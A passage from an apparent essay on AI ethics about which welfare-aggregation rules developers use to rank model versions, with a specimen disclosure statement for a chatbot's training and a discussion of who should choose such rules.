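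A developer could use the table for the artificial population to build a partial order that ranks the new version as better only if the total, the average and both prioritarian measures favour it. At the starting point all four do, so the developer can release it. If the objection is stronger or newcomers are added, the measures disagree and the system refers the decision to a person. The developer still has to choose which measures to include, and adding more means that fewer decisions can be made without a person.

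Eckersley considers other responses for a system that can't compare its options, including doing nothing, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better action, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing, like leaving a disputed rule in place, favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement. If the system has probabilities, it can take the action most likely to be best when that action's lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Somebody has to decide how large the lead must be, but the system shows people which decisions depend on a disputed principle, which a single score would hide.

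### A specimen disclosure statement

Most of what these checks find would fit on a page. A company with an ordinary chatbot might publish something like this, with invented figures:

> We trained this chatbot on 60,000 comparisons by 1,200 paid adults in five countries, who told us which answers they personally preferred. Each person has equal weight, however many comparisons they made. Children, animals and people affected by other users' conversations had no vote, but our written policy limits harm to them. Training ranks answers by how often these adults prefer them to other answers we sampled. It does not measure how much anyone gains or loses, and it gives no priority to people who are badly off. We also track mean satisfaction among current users. This figure can rise when unhappy users leave, so we survey a sample of former users every quarter and report both results. Before release,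 we compared two versions. Version A had the higher mean satisfaction, and version B had the higher satisfaction among the least satisfied tenth of users. Our product committee chose A, and its reasons are attached. We have not designed or tested this system for decisions that affect how many people will be born.

The statement names the rule and describes its effects, because few readers would know what "Bradley-Terry" or "Borda" implies for them. It also discloses that another defensible measure would have led to a different release. A company whose system does affect births would have to replace the last paragraph with its neutral level, or explain why it uses an average.

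Publishing the rule before calculating the results would make it harder for a company to pick a rule that favours the version it wants. Letting outside auditors run the artificial-population tests on the real training code would also help.

### Who may choose the rule

Publishing a rule doesn't give a company the right to choose it. A public vote can't settle the choice by itself either, because a vote already needs a list of voters and a way to count them, as Baum argued about standing, measurement and aggregation. Some person or body has to make the first choice, so it matters a great deal who can overrule them.

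A developer may be able to choose the objective for a chatbot's tone, because users can change the settings or go elsewhere. Patients can't easily leave the system that allocates their hospital's treatments, which is a reason to let a public body they can hold to account choose that system's objective. The developer's technical staff could still calculate what each objective would imply and give the results to a health authority. Scovronick and colleagues made this kind of comparison for carbon prices, without declaring either objective correct.

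Accountability of this sort fails when a decision affects who will be born, because the people with the most at stake can't complain, vote or switch to a competitor. Whoever decides for them can at least avoid irreversible actions where total, average and prioritarian rules lead to different choices, so that later generations can still choose a different rule.
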